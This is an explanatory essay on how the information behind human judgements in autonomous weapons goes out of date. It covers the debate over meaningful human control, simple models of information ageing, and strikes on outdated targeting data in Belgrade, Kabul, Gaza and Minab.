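# Timely human judgement in autonomous systems: how information goes out of date and when to stop an operation

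## What makes a human judgement timely

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, carries out a task without a person approving each step. The most disputed kind is the autonomous weapon, which, after activation, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016) pointed out that armed forces were already using such weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026, the members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

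Much of the debate on autonomous weapons concerns how much control people must keep over them, and part of that question is about time. The person who activates a weapon judges the situation from what they know about the place, the people in it and the circumstances. This contextual information gets older while the weapon operates. Operators of road vehicles, industrial machines and trading programs face the same difficulty, but the demand for a "timely" human judgement developed in the debate on weapons.

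### One operation, minute by minute

In a hypothetical case, a commander believes that military vehicles are hiding somewhere in a small area and sends an autonomous weapon to find and strike them. Everything the commander knows about who and what is in the area comes from one drone survey at 14:00.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event | Age of the survey in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
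| 14:00 | The drone observes the area | – | 0 |
| 14:08 | The report reaches the commander | 8 | 8 |
| 14:12 | The commander decides to go ahead | 4 | 12 |
| 14:15 | The crew activates the weapon | 3 | 15 |
| 14:20 | The weapon arrives and starts to search | 5 | 20 |
| 14:55 | The weapon strikes a vehicle | 35 | 55 |

The last column gives the information age, which is the time since anyone last observed the situation. At the strike it is 55 minutes, the total time spent reporting, deciding, preparing, flying and searching.

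The commander decided quickly, four minutes after the report arrived, but the survey was already 12 minutes old by then and aged another 43 minutes before the strike. Deciding in ten seconds would have reduced the information age at the strike only from 55 minutes to a little over 51. If the commander had checked a second survey, taken at 14:15, before the search began, the information age would have fallen to 40 minutes.

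Some information goes out of date faster than other information. A commander's road map may still be good after several years, while a survey of who is on those roads may be useless within the hour.

The weapon's own sensors provide newer information about the vehicle, which they detect at 14:55. The weapon compares what it senses with a target profile, a stored set of signs (such as a certain heat pattern) that stands for "military vehicle". Unless its designers have built in further checks, this comparison does not show who has walked into the street since 14:00 or whether the strike is still worth making. The commander learns nothing from the sensors unless the weapon sends data back.

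### What the commander has to judge

The main questions for human judgement come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who are not fighting. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, meaning steps that are practicable in the circumstances at the time.

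The facts that determine whether an attack is lawful can change within an hour. Soldiers may abandon a vehicle, or a family may stop beside it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules for attacks, an object is a lawful target only if destroying it would offer a military advantage at the time, so a commander cannot settle the question in the morning for the rest of the day.

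### How time entered the idea of human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British not-for-profit organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace it to a 2013 paper. By their summary, that paper had three requirements, none of which mentioned time: adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability.

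A year later, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns on the issue, added several requirements about time. *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) made it a minimum condition that a commander have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander also needed enough time to deliberate and a means of suspending the attack rapidly.

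Article 36 settled on something milder in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared in April 2016 for a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva. The paper lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; a framework of accountability; and "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention".

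Moyes claims that the information behind a judgement becomes less accurate and relevant over time. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper for the same meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) conclude that a person therefore has to start the system while the contextual information is still relevant. Moyes also claims that a system operating over a longer period may need some capacity for intervention, such as a way to stop its independent operation, to stay under the necessary human control.

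Accuracy and relevance can fail separately. The survey becomes inaccurate when people or objects enter or leave the area in ways the commander could not anticipate, and irrelevant when the commander's intent changes, for instance because the enemy unit has surrendered. Moyes mentions both kinds of change.

The two claims rest on reasoning, not measurements. The argument is roughly that a commander controls an outcome to the extent that they can predict it. Prediction depends on how the technology interacts with its surroundings, so a commander who understands the surroundings less well has less control. If the surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer independent operation makes that understanding worse. The comparison assumes equal complexity because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small piece of land. It also assumes independent operation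 because, if new information reaches the commander during the search and they can act on it, the ageing starts again from the new observation. Article 36 (2015) had already listed similar factors that reduce control, along with broader target indicators and surroundings with more people and objects that match them.

Moyes ties this to the legal meaning of "attack". In IHL an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and the rules on targeting apply to each attack. Those rules are directed at people, so on his reading a machine cannot go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. A programmer cannot supply these judgements in advance, because a machine that responds to heat patterns is carrying out a process that a commander foresaw, not applying the law. Each judgement therefore has to hold for the whole of one attack. Moyes worries that autonomy will stretch the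 concept until a single "attack" covers many strikes over a wide area and a long time. On this argument a judgement must expire at some point, but Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined in practical terms how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

### Weapons that nobody could call back

Horowitz and Scharre thought ICRAC's conditions unrealistic. People have fought without real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, they wrote, and a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A standard of control that hardly anyone in the history of war has met is little help in identifying what autonomy changes. They regard even "fire and forget" weapons, which no one can recall after launch, as under effective control, provided that trained operators understand the weapon's behavior and its limits. The operator needs enough information about the target, weapon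 and context to make an informed decision on whether the action is lawful.

This argument is persuasive against ICRAC, but much weaker against the 2016 wording, which connects the need for a stop with longer operation. A rock is in the air for a few seconds, and what the thrower saw is still true when it lands. When a weapon searches for an hour, what its operator saw at launch may no longer be true. The cruise missiles that Horowitz and Scharre also mention fall between these cases. A missile may take a long time to reach a building, and although the building will not move, the people around it can.

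### What the 2016 paper leaves open

Moyes does not say how fast information degrades or how long a system may run before it needs a stop, and even then he says only that the stop "may" be necessary. Roff and Moyes write that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context (including how much unintended harm is possible) and the structures of accountability. Their answer is honest, but a commander could not apply it.

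Moyes illustrates the difficulty using a group of fighting vehicles. If the group is in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about, one judgement covering all of them may be reasonable. As the same vehicles spread over more ground, the commander knows less about each place. At some point the legal assessment is no longer reasonable, and he says the law alone does not identify that point.

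A follow-up paper, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), turned the element into questions for officials who review new weapons, but set no thresholds. Can the commander limit the period of force tightly enough to judge whether outside circumstances might change and make a strike ineffective, undesirable or illegal? How long can the system run, and how many times can it apply force? Does it report back enough for an informed judgement about letting it continue, and can the commander deactivate it or change its parameters? According to the paper, the answers can affect one another, so a weapon with broad target profiles might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time.

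Roff and Moyes place the judgement within an operation at the tactical level, with the people who direct the individual attack. They do not consider an order from a distant headquarters enough. They accept that several people may share the work, as long as someone is able to act and others can identify who failed to. They say that states will decide what counts as sufficient judgement, and that this choice is political.

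### Approving, supervising and setting limits

What counts as timely also depends on what the person does during the operation. A person may approve each action, watch the system with the power to stop it, or set its limits beforehand and then leave it alone. These roles are usually described as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* uses the last two labels for the categories of the US directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the categories.

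When a person must approve each action, their information has to be fresh at the moment of approval, and the effect has to follow soon afterwards. Suppose the weapon sends the commander a live picture at 14:54 and waits for approval. The commander's information about the vehicle is now seconds old, but their information about the side street outside the frame is still 54 minutes old. The person also needs time to think. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and a weapon that fires at each press. The person may respond very fast, but they are not making a judgement because they know nothing about the target.

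When a human supervises the weapon, their judgement is timely only if they can stop the weapon in time. If civilians come up to the vehicle at 14:53, the supervisor has to notice them, decide and send a command, and the weapon has to respond, all before the last moment at which a stop can still prevent the strike. The stopping time is the total time this takes, from the civilians' arrival until the weapon has stopped.

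For some weapons, human judgement can never be timely, at least for a single shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against incoming missiles and rockets, where an engagement may be too short for a person to respond. People decide on the rules of engagement and on activation, and switch the system off if the context is no longer appropriate. Their supervision is timely for slow changes, such as the approach of an airliner some minutes away, but too slow for an individual interception. ICRAC was prepared to tolerate such systems when they defend against military objects, noting that they stand in fixed positions in uncluttered surroundings, with little risk to civilians and people constantly ready to shut them down.

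A person who only sets limits in advance must make every judgement before activation, and those judgements must hold until the end of the permitted period, whenever the strike comes. If a commander relies on information from 14:00 and allows the weapon to search until 15:20, the relevant information age is 80 minutes, even if the weapon strikes at 14:55. This is why Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls for legal obligations on users to control the time, duration and location of use.

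Roff and Moyes blur the distinction between a stop and a limit by allowing "timely intervention" to come from another system or process as well as from a human. At picosecond speeds, only another system or process can intervene in time. But a timer that ends the search at 15:20 carries out a decision someone made before 14:20, so the search will continue even if a school bus arrives at 14:30.

### The example in figures

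The operation above also serves for the calculations further on, with these figures:

- The weapon searches an area of 2 km by 2 km for military vehicles.
- The search lasts up to 60 minutes.
- The last survey of the area is 20 minutes old when the search begins.
- Civilians enter the area on average twice an hour.

All the numbers are invented. They describe no real weapon or place, and they are round so that a reader can check the sums.

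If civilians enter the area twice an hour on average, the average number of entries since the survey is two-thirds when the search begins, 20 minutes after the survey, and about 2.7 when the search ends an hour later. If they entered only once a week, the survey would almost certainly still be accurate about civilians after those 80 minutes.

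## How to estimate how fast information goes out of date

The 14:00 survey showed the commander where the vehicles were, which buildings stood near them and who was in the street. A planner has to consider separately how fast each of these goes out of date. Article 36 named two causes of information going out of date: movement in or out of the area and a change of intent. The table splits the first in two and adds three more.

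| Cause | In the example | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| The target moves | The vehicles drive away | Their speed and the roads |
| Civilians enter or leave | A family stops beside a vehicle | Traffic, the time of day, fighting nearby |
| An object changes its use | Soldiers leave a warehouse and a charity stores food there | Decisions by whoever holds it |
| The commander's intent changes | The enemy unit surrenders | Events elsewhere |
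| The operation changes the scene | A first strike draws rescuers | The weapon's own actions |
| An adversary deceives | Soldiers set up a decoy | What the adversary knows about the survey |

A building keeps its position for decades because only construction or demolition can change it. Its occupants change whenever someone walks through the door. The building's use may stay the same for years and then change in an afternoon, and a drone overhead might show no difference.

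The lifetime of a fact also depends on how precise it needs to be. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second. If the commander needs to know its position to within ten metres, an observation stays accurate enough for less than a second. It lasts 90 seconds if one kilometre is close enough, and "somewhere in this province" may remain true all afternoon. A planner should therefore decide how much error is acceptable for the judgement before asking how old the information is.

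The last three causes in the table differ from steady drift. A strike changes the scene at once, so what the commander knew about the street at 14:54 is suspect at 14:56, even if it was recent. When the enemy surrenders, headquarters may hear of it within minutes, but the order the weapon is still carrying out is out of date. A decoy that was already there at 14:00 makes the survey wrong from the start.

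### How far a vehicle could have gone

In the Second World War, when a submarine torpedoed a ship in a convoy, the burning ship marked where the submarine must have been, and the escorts had to find the submarine after it had moved. In *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, Hohzaki and Washburn (2001) study this kind of search, in which a target reveals its position at one moment and knows it has done so. They note that the same problem arises on land when a mobile launcher fires a missile.

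The simplest model needs only the target's top speed, v. In time t the target can travel at most a distance vt, in any direction, so it must be inside a circle with that radius. Naval analysts call this the farthest-on circle, and its area is π(vt)². For a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h:

- After 10 minutes, the radius is 6.7 km and the area is about 140 km².
- After 20 minutes, the radius is 13.3 km and the area is about 560 km².

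Twice the time gives four times the area, because the formula squares the time.

The commander in the example sends the weapon to search 4 km², less than 1% of the area the vehicles could have reached by the time the search begins. A vehicle in the middle of the search area could leave it in 90 seconds. The plan therefore also depends on the belief that the vehicles are hiding and will stay where they are. That belief can go out of date too, and the formula gives no rate for it.

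Starting a search late can reduce the chance of ever finding the target. Analysts call this delay "time late" (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2003). In the simple version of the model, a searcher covers ground at a constant rate and spreads the effort evenly over the circle. As the circle grows, the chance of finding the target in the next minute falls in inverse proportion to the square of the elapsed time. Hohzaki and Washburn use a searcher that covers 200 square nautical miles an hour and a submarine that can do 15 knots. If the submarine could keep up that speed indefinitely, a search that started half an hour late would have about a 43% chance of ever finding it, and one that started an hour late would have about a 25% chance.

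The circle is an upper limit, and knowledge about the target can shrink it. A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water, and the typical one in the 2001 paper can hold 15 knots for only 2.28 hours. After eight hours it can be at most about 83 nautical miles away instead of 120, which cuts the area by more than half. Roads can also limit where a target could be. A vehicle that cannot leave a single road could be anywhere along about 13 km of it after 10 minutes and 27 km after 20, so the length to search grows in proportion to the time rather than to its square.

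If the target's position is out of date, the weapon will most likely find nothing. Outdated information about civilians is more dangerous and requires a different model.

### Whether anyone has entered the area

Civilians enter from outside at times the commander cannot predict, rather than spreading out from a known point. The usual model for such events is the Poisson process, in which entries are independent of one another and equally likely at any moment. Its only input is the average rate, λ, which is two entries an hour in the example.

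The formula can be derived by dividing time into minutes. At two entries an hour, the chance of an entry in any given minute is about 1 in 30, so the chance of a minute without an entry is 29/30. The chance that nobody enters in the first 20 minutes is therefore (29/30)²⁰, or 50.8%. As the time slices get shorter, the result approaches e^(−λt), with t in hours. For 20 minutes this is e^(−2/3), or 51.3%.

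| Time | Minutes since the survey | Chance that nobody has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 14:08, the report arrives | 8 | 77% |
| 14:20, the search begins | 20 | 51% |
| 14:55, the strike | 55 | 16% |
| 15:20, the search ends | 80 | 7% |

The chance of a change passes 10% after 3.2 minutes, well before the commander has even received the report.

When several independent causes could each make the survey wrong, their rates add up. Suppose soldiers abandon a vehicle about once in ten hours and new orders arrive about once a day. Adding these rates to the one for civilians gives about 2.14 changes an hour, and the chance of a change passes 10% after 3.0 minutes instead of 3.2. The most frequent cause accounts for most of the total, so better information about the rarer ones barely improves the estimate.

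The formula gives the chance that nobody has entered, but a commander may care more about whether anyone is there now, which also depends on how soon people leave. Suppose that the survey showed no civilians and that each one who enters stays for a random length of time, averaging 15 minutes. The chance that the area is empty is then about 69% when the search begins, and it levels off near 61%. That is also the chance that the area is empty on any such afternoon, so by the end of the search the commander knows no more about whether civilians are present than someone who knows only how busy the place usually is.

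Neither figure is the chance that a strike will hurt somebody, because a person can enter an area of 4 km² and stay far from every vehicle in it.

### The age of a stream of reports

So far the commander has had one survey. When reports keep coming, the age of the newest one goes up and down, and communications engineers have studied how to keep it low. *Real-time status* (Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, 2012) examines how often a source should send updates. The question had come up in simulations of cars exchanging safety messages, according to *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field.

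The age of information at time t is t − u(t), where u(t) is the time when the source created the newest update that has arrived. This equals the information age in the example if the source creates its update at the moment of observation. Age differs from delay, which is measured for a single message. If a report takes two seconds to arrive and no other report follows for an hour, its delay is still two seconds, but the age of the information has reached an hour.

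On a graph, the age of the information looks like the teeth of a saw. Suppose a drone surveys the area every 10 minutes and each report takes 8 minutes to reach the commander. When a report arrives, the age drops to 8 minutes. It then rises steadily to 18 minutes, when the next report brings it back to 8. The average is 13 minutes. Surveys every 5 minutes would lower the average to 10.5 minutes, but even more frequent surveys could not bring it below 8.

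This calculation assumes that the reports never get in each other's way. If they share a link that handles them one at a time in order of arrival, they can form a queue, and every new report has to wait behind older ones. Yates and colleagues give the average age when reports leave at random moments and take a random time to transmit:

(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of reports the link can handle per unit of time, and ρ is the number sent per unit of time divided by μ. The term 1/ρ is large when reports are rare. The last term comes from queueing and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The table below gives results for a link that needs one minute per report on average. Its last column uses another formula from the same survey, for a link that keeps only the newest waiting report.

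| Reports sent per hour | Average age, oldest first (minutes) | Average age, keeping only the newest in the queue (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 54 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| 57 | 20.1 | 2.4 |

With a first-come, first-served queue, the best rate is about 32 reports an hour, which leaves the link idle 47% of the time. Sending 57 an hour makes the commander's information almost six times as old. When several sources share the queue, each one also has to allow for the others' traffic, but Yates and Kaul show in *Real-Time Status Updating* that each still has a best rate. An analyst who works through drone images in the order they arrive would produce the same effect as a radio link.

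Throwing away old reports nearly always helps, but interrupting a report during transmission to send a newer one can backfire. If every report takes exactly the same time to send and new ones arrive too fast, hardly any report gets through before the next one interrupts it.

*WiSwarm* (Tripathi, Kadota and colleagues, 2022) tested some of these ideas on real drones, which filmed moving objects and sent the video over WiFi to a central computer that told them where to fly. The new software sent the newest images first and let the computer choose which drone should transmit next, giving priority to drones with old information, a reliable link or a fast-moving object. In stationary tests with fourteen small computers in place of drones, the information was 109 times fresher than with ordinary WiFi, and the tracking error was a quarter as large. In flight, ordinary WiFi supported at most two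 drones, while the new software supported at least five. The software also stopped the drones from transmitting over one another, so sending the newest images first accounts for only part of the gain.

### Counting age only while the picture is wrong

The age of information alone is a poor guide to its error. Yates and colleagues point out that when someone estimates the state of a physical system from old measurements, the error may level off or grow exponentially as the measurements age, depending on whether the system is stable. The calculation above showed that the error levels off for the number of civilians in the area.

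Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019) similarly object, in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, that the age of information keeps rising even when nothing has changed and the monitor's picture is perfect. Recording only whether the picture is wrong ignores how long it has been wrong, so the penalty is the same after one minute as after a hundred. In their example, a machine overheats while its monitor indicates a normal temperature, and the damage gets worse the longer this goes on.

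The age of incorrect information multiplies a penalty for time by a penalty for error. In its simplest form, it is zero while the information is correct, and otherwise it is the time since the information was last correct. A user can also choose an error penalty that ignores small errors, or a time penalty that grows faster than the elapsed time.

Suppose a survey at 14:00 showed an empty street, but a family enters it at 14:25 and leaves at 14:40. The age of information rises steadily from zero at 14:00 to 40 minutes at 14:40. The age of incorrect information stays at zero until 14:25, rises to 15 minutes by 14:40 and returns to zero when the family leaves.

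This seems closer to what a commander cares about, but it has two drawbacks here. For a single strike, it matters only whether the picture is wrong at 14:55, not how long it has been wrong, so the plain error measure would do. The growing penalty suits harm that builds up, as with the overheating machine or a weapon that keeps striking.

The other drawback is that a commander cannot calculate it without knowing the true state of the scene. In the model of Maatouk and colleagues, the sender observes the process directly and uses acknowledgements to track the receiver's estimate, so it can detect when that estimate is wrong. A drone that stayed over the area could do the same, and report only when the scene no longer matched the commander's last picture. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) covers the case where the receiver has to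 request updates without knowing whether its estimate is wrong.

When a sensor reports only changes, the absence of a report is also information. If a lookout has promised to report anyone who enters, 40 minutes without a message is evidence that nobody has. Yates and colleagues make the general point that when a source times its updates by watching the process, the error may no longer depend on age alone. This evidence depends on a working link, however, because a broken radio produces the same silence.

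### Robots that people control from a distance

*K-AoI* (Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the age of information into a physical error in remote control by multiplying age by speed, which gives a distance. An operator moved a virtual copy of a robot arm, and the real arm followed it over a network. A half-second delay does no harm while the arm is still, but at 500 mm per second it puts the arm and its copy 250 mm apart. In 11 trials under seven network conditions, 95% of the distance readings were below 31 mm on the best network and below 393 mm on a simulated satellite link. On the satellite link, the error was often not largest when the information was oldest (the rank correlation between age and error was 0.22).

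That low correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the distances were not measured separately. They were estimated by multiplying age by a speed that kept changing, and the result of that calculation does not follow age closely. The software also counted time from when the last message arrived rather than when it was created, so it left out the time the message spent in transit, which the commander in the example has to add. Multiplying age by speed is still a sound method, and it is the one-dimensional version of the farthest-on circle.

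The time an observation takes also adds to its age. Tadrous (2026), in *AoI-Aware Multi-Robot Sensing and Transport on Connected Graphs*, models robots that inspect several places while other robots carry the results to a base. He counts age from the start of the inspection. If an inspection takes μ steps on average and the base is d steps away, the average age is at least 2μ − 2 + d. With 10-minute inspections, a 5-minute journey and one-minute steps, that minimum is 23 minutes. Faster carriers can save at most the 5 minutes of travel, so reducing the rest requires faster inspection. The result is theoretical, with simulations to illustrate it, but the same problem affects a drone that takes ten minutes to film an area, because its first images are already ten minutes old when it finishes.

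A person who supervises a robot also has to get commands to it. *Minimizing Task-Oriented Age of Information for Remote Monitoring with Pre-Identification* (2025) describes a measure for this, the "age of loop", which falls only when a report has arrived at one end and a command at the other. This seems right for a supervisor who is supposed to intervene, because the age keeps rising when the command link fails, even if the live video is perfect.

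Other researchers argue that the measure should depend on the task. *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives each robot in a team a deadline for information and a limit on the error it can tolerate. In simulations, choosing what to send on this basis made tasks about 33% more reliable than using the age of information, and 44% more reliable than using the age of incorrect information. This fits the earlier point about precision, since a road map and a head count need different deadlines. However, someone still has to set the deadlines and tolerances.

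### Where the models break down

The engineers who build these systems can usually measure how fast the arm moves or how long a message takes. A commander rarely has a count of how many people enter a village per hour, and a count from before the fighting may be misleading.

Watching an area for a while gives only limited evidence of how often people enter it. Suppose a drone watched from 13:00 to 14:00 and nobody entered. Even at a true rate of three entries an hour, 5% of hours would be empty, so by the usual statistical standard the planner cannot rule that rate out. At that rate, the chance that nobody enters between 14:00 and 14:20 is only 37%. To rule out a rate of one entry a week by the same standard, the drone would have to watch for three weeks without seeing anyone enter.

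An average rate also doesn't show whether people arrive separately or in groups. Two people an hour could mean two separate walkers, or a minibus with ten passengers every five hours. With the minibus, the chance that nobody has entered by the end of the search is 77% instead of 7%, but if the minibus has arrived, the survey is off by ten people.

The rate can also vary with the time of day. An average of two entries an hour is 48 a day, and if all of them fall in twelve hours of daylight, the daytime rate is four an hour. The chance that nobody has entered by 14:20 is then 26%, and by 15:20 it is 0.5%. If a school nearby lets out at 14:30, almost all the risk may fall within a few minutes, at a time the planner could have looked up. The planner can account for a changing rate by adding up the expected entries over the period instead of multiplying λ by t, but has to know about the school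 to include its effect.

An adversary is harder to model, because the arrival formula assumes that people come and go regardless of when the drone was overhead. Soldiers who saw it leave can move straight away, so the largest change may come in the first few minutes. They can also move unpredictably. Hohzaki and Washburn solved a simplified version of their submarine search, in which the submarine had 25,312 possible routes. Its best strategy was to choose at random among about a fifth of them. The most likely route, with a chance of about 10%, was to use all its energy on one sprint at the start and then stay put, so a searcher who assumed it kept fleeing at a steady speed would look in the wrong place.

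Deception also breaks the assumption that the information was right when it was new. If there is a 10% chance that the drone missed someone or mistook a decoy for a vehicle, every figure in the table of arrivals must be multiplied by 0.9. The chance that the survey is still right about civilians when the search begins then falls from 51% to 46%, and faster reporting cannot recover the difference.

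Some knowledge does not go out of date at a rate that can be estimated. A commander may know that a local truce is under discussion, or that people in this district store furniture in the kind of truck the army uses. A truce happens once or not at all, so it has no frequency to estimate. The fact about the trucks may never change, but if the commander does not know it, even a survey from one minute ago will not help.

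### What a planner can still work out

Most of these objections don't apply to the farthest-on circle, because it does not depend on probabilities. If the vehicle's top speed really is 40 km/h and its position at 14:00 was correct, then at 14:20 it is within 13.3 km of that position, whatever its driver intends. A planner can use the circle to rule out places outside it, but not to tell where inside it the vehicle is.

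A planner who cannot estimate how often civilians arrive can instead work out how low the rate would have to be for the survey to remain valid. For a 90% chance that no one has entered by the end of the search, 80 minutes after the drone passed, civilians would have to enter less than once every twelve and a half hours, or fewer than two a day. That may be believable for a patch of desert, but it is not for a village street in the afternoon, and the planner can reject the assumption there without knowing whether the true rate is one an hour or ten.

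A range of rates can also be enough to decide whether information is too old. If the rate is between one and seven entries every two hours, the chance of a change passes 10% between 1.8 and 12.6 minutes after the survey. The survey is already 20 minutes old when the search begins, so the chance is above 10% at every rate in the range. More work on the estimate would not change this, and the commander needs another source of information about civilians or a plan that does not depend on their absence.

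When planners can't estimate how fast a piece of information goes out of date, they can at least list the facts that would reverse the decision if they changed, and who would learn of each change first. For example, if headquarters would be the first to learn of a truce, planners can measure how long a message from headquarters takes to reach someone who can act on it.

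## What strikes on outdated information show

People approved all the strikes described here. The cases stand in for autonomous weapons because comparable public records about those weapons are scarce.

Information can mislead a commander in three ways. It may have been right when someone gathered it but since gone out of date, it may have been wrong from the start, or someone may have corrected it without the correction reaching the person who decides. A new observation fixes information that is out of date, but it may not fix information that was wrong from the start, because the observer can repeat the mistake. Delivering an existing correction requires no new observation, only a connection between two people or two databases.

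### Belgrade, 7 May 1999

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. That July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, about 300 metres away.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | China moves its embassy to a new site across the river |
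| Early 1999 | Intelligence officers estimate where the agency is from its street address |
| Before the strike | Reviewers check the spot against databases that still have the embassy at its old site |
| 7 May 1999 | The bombs hit the embassy |

The embassy would probably have survived if either its own recorded position or the agency's had been correct. The agency's was wrong from the start, because the officers had worked it out from the numbering of nearby streets, a method far too rough for aiming a bomb. The embassy's had been right until 1996 and was three years out of date by the time of the strike.

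Before the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right target and telephoned colleagues about it, but this did not lead anyone to stop the mission. A call to almost anyone who had visited the embassy since 1996 would have settled the matter. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul drone strike relied on very recent information. It came days after a suicide bombing at the airport killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* recounts that an American strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified Zemerai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed him as he drove around the city. The strike on his white Toyota killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation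 finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

Ahmadi was an aid worker all day, so the identification was wrong from the start, and more hours of surveillance produced newer images of him without correcting the error. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to confirmation bias, limited communication and the heightened threat. Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, and a live video feed provides a steady supply of new evidence that can be misread this way.

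Said found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the strike. He had weeks to go through the data, while the strike cell had to absorb it and decide "in a matter of hours", as he says in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also told reporters that the analysts could easily have missed the child, according to The Washington Times (2021). The video arrived before the strike, but no one who could call it off learned what the video showed. Even an analyst who saw the child at once would have had only two minutes, minus the missile's flight time, to convince the others.

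So the two errors needed different checks. Someone who had not helped follow the car, and whose job was to argue that the driver was harmless, might have caught the mistaken identity. To spot the child, the cell needed someone who only watched for civilians. Either check might still have failed. Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike, according to a report in The Truth International.

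Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) notes that the Pentagon released a fact sheet but kept the full report classified, so outsiders cannot check much of the investigation. Said, the investigator, found no violation of the law of war and blamed an "aggregate process breakdown". He also warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account is a reason to question the methods behind the whole drone programme.

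### Homes in Gaza, 2023–24

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants, and another system that alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The bombing could follow hours later, and sometimes it killed the man's family after he had left.

This is a clear case of information going out of date. The alert was correct when it came, but the man then went to sleep somewhere else and nobody checked again. A second check just before the bomb's release would have shown that he had left. The officers said they sometimes checked again before a strike and sometimes relied on a target having been at home in the last few hours.

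The 20 seconds or so that an officer spent reviewing each person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was male, drew the most attention. That is very little time to decide whether someone is a militant. But a 20-minute review of the same old alert would not have helped establish where he was, and the delay might have made the alert a worse guide to his location.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its analysts examine each target individually. The officers mostly described a pattern rather than individual strikes with dates, so their accounts cannot provide a timeline like the one for Belgrade.

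### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in October 2026 Pentagon officials were planning to delay the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

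Several established outlets nevertheless attribute the strike to old target data. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding to that effect on 11 March, and Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* had two sources of its own the same day. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which rests on interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. CNN added details in July, which Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and a Greek summary, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), relay. Nearly all the sources are anonymous. Together they give this sequence:

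| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and a Revolutionary Guard base form one compound |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard |
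| Early 2026 | Senior commanders approve the site despite a warning that its data are years old |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The target record had once been correct, but by the day of the strike it had been wrong for about ten years. For the last six or seven of those years, a correction existed in the American intelligence system, but the people who built the strike list would not see it there.

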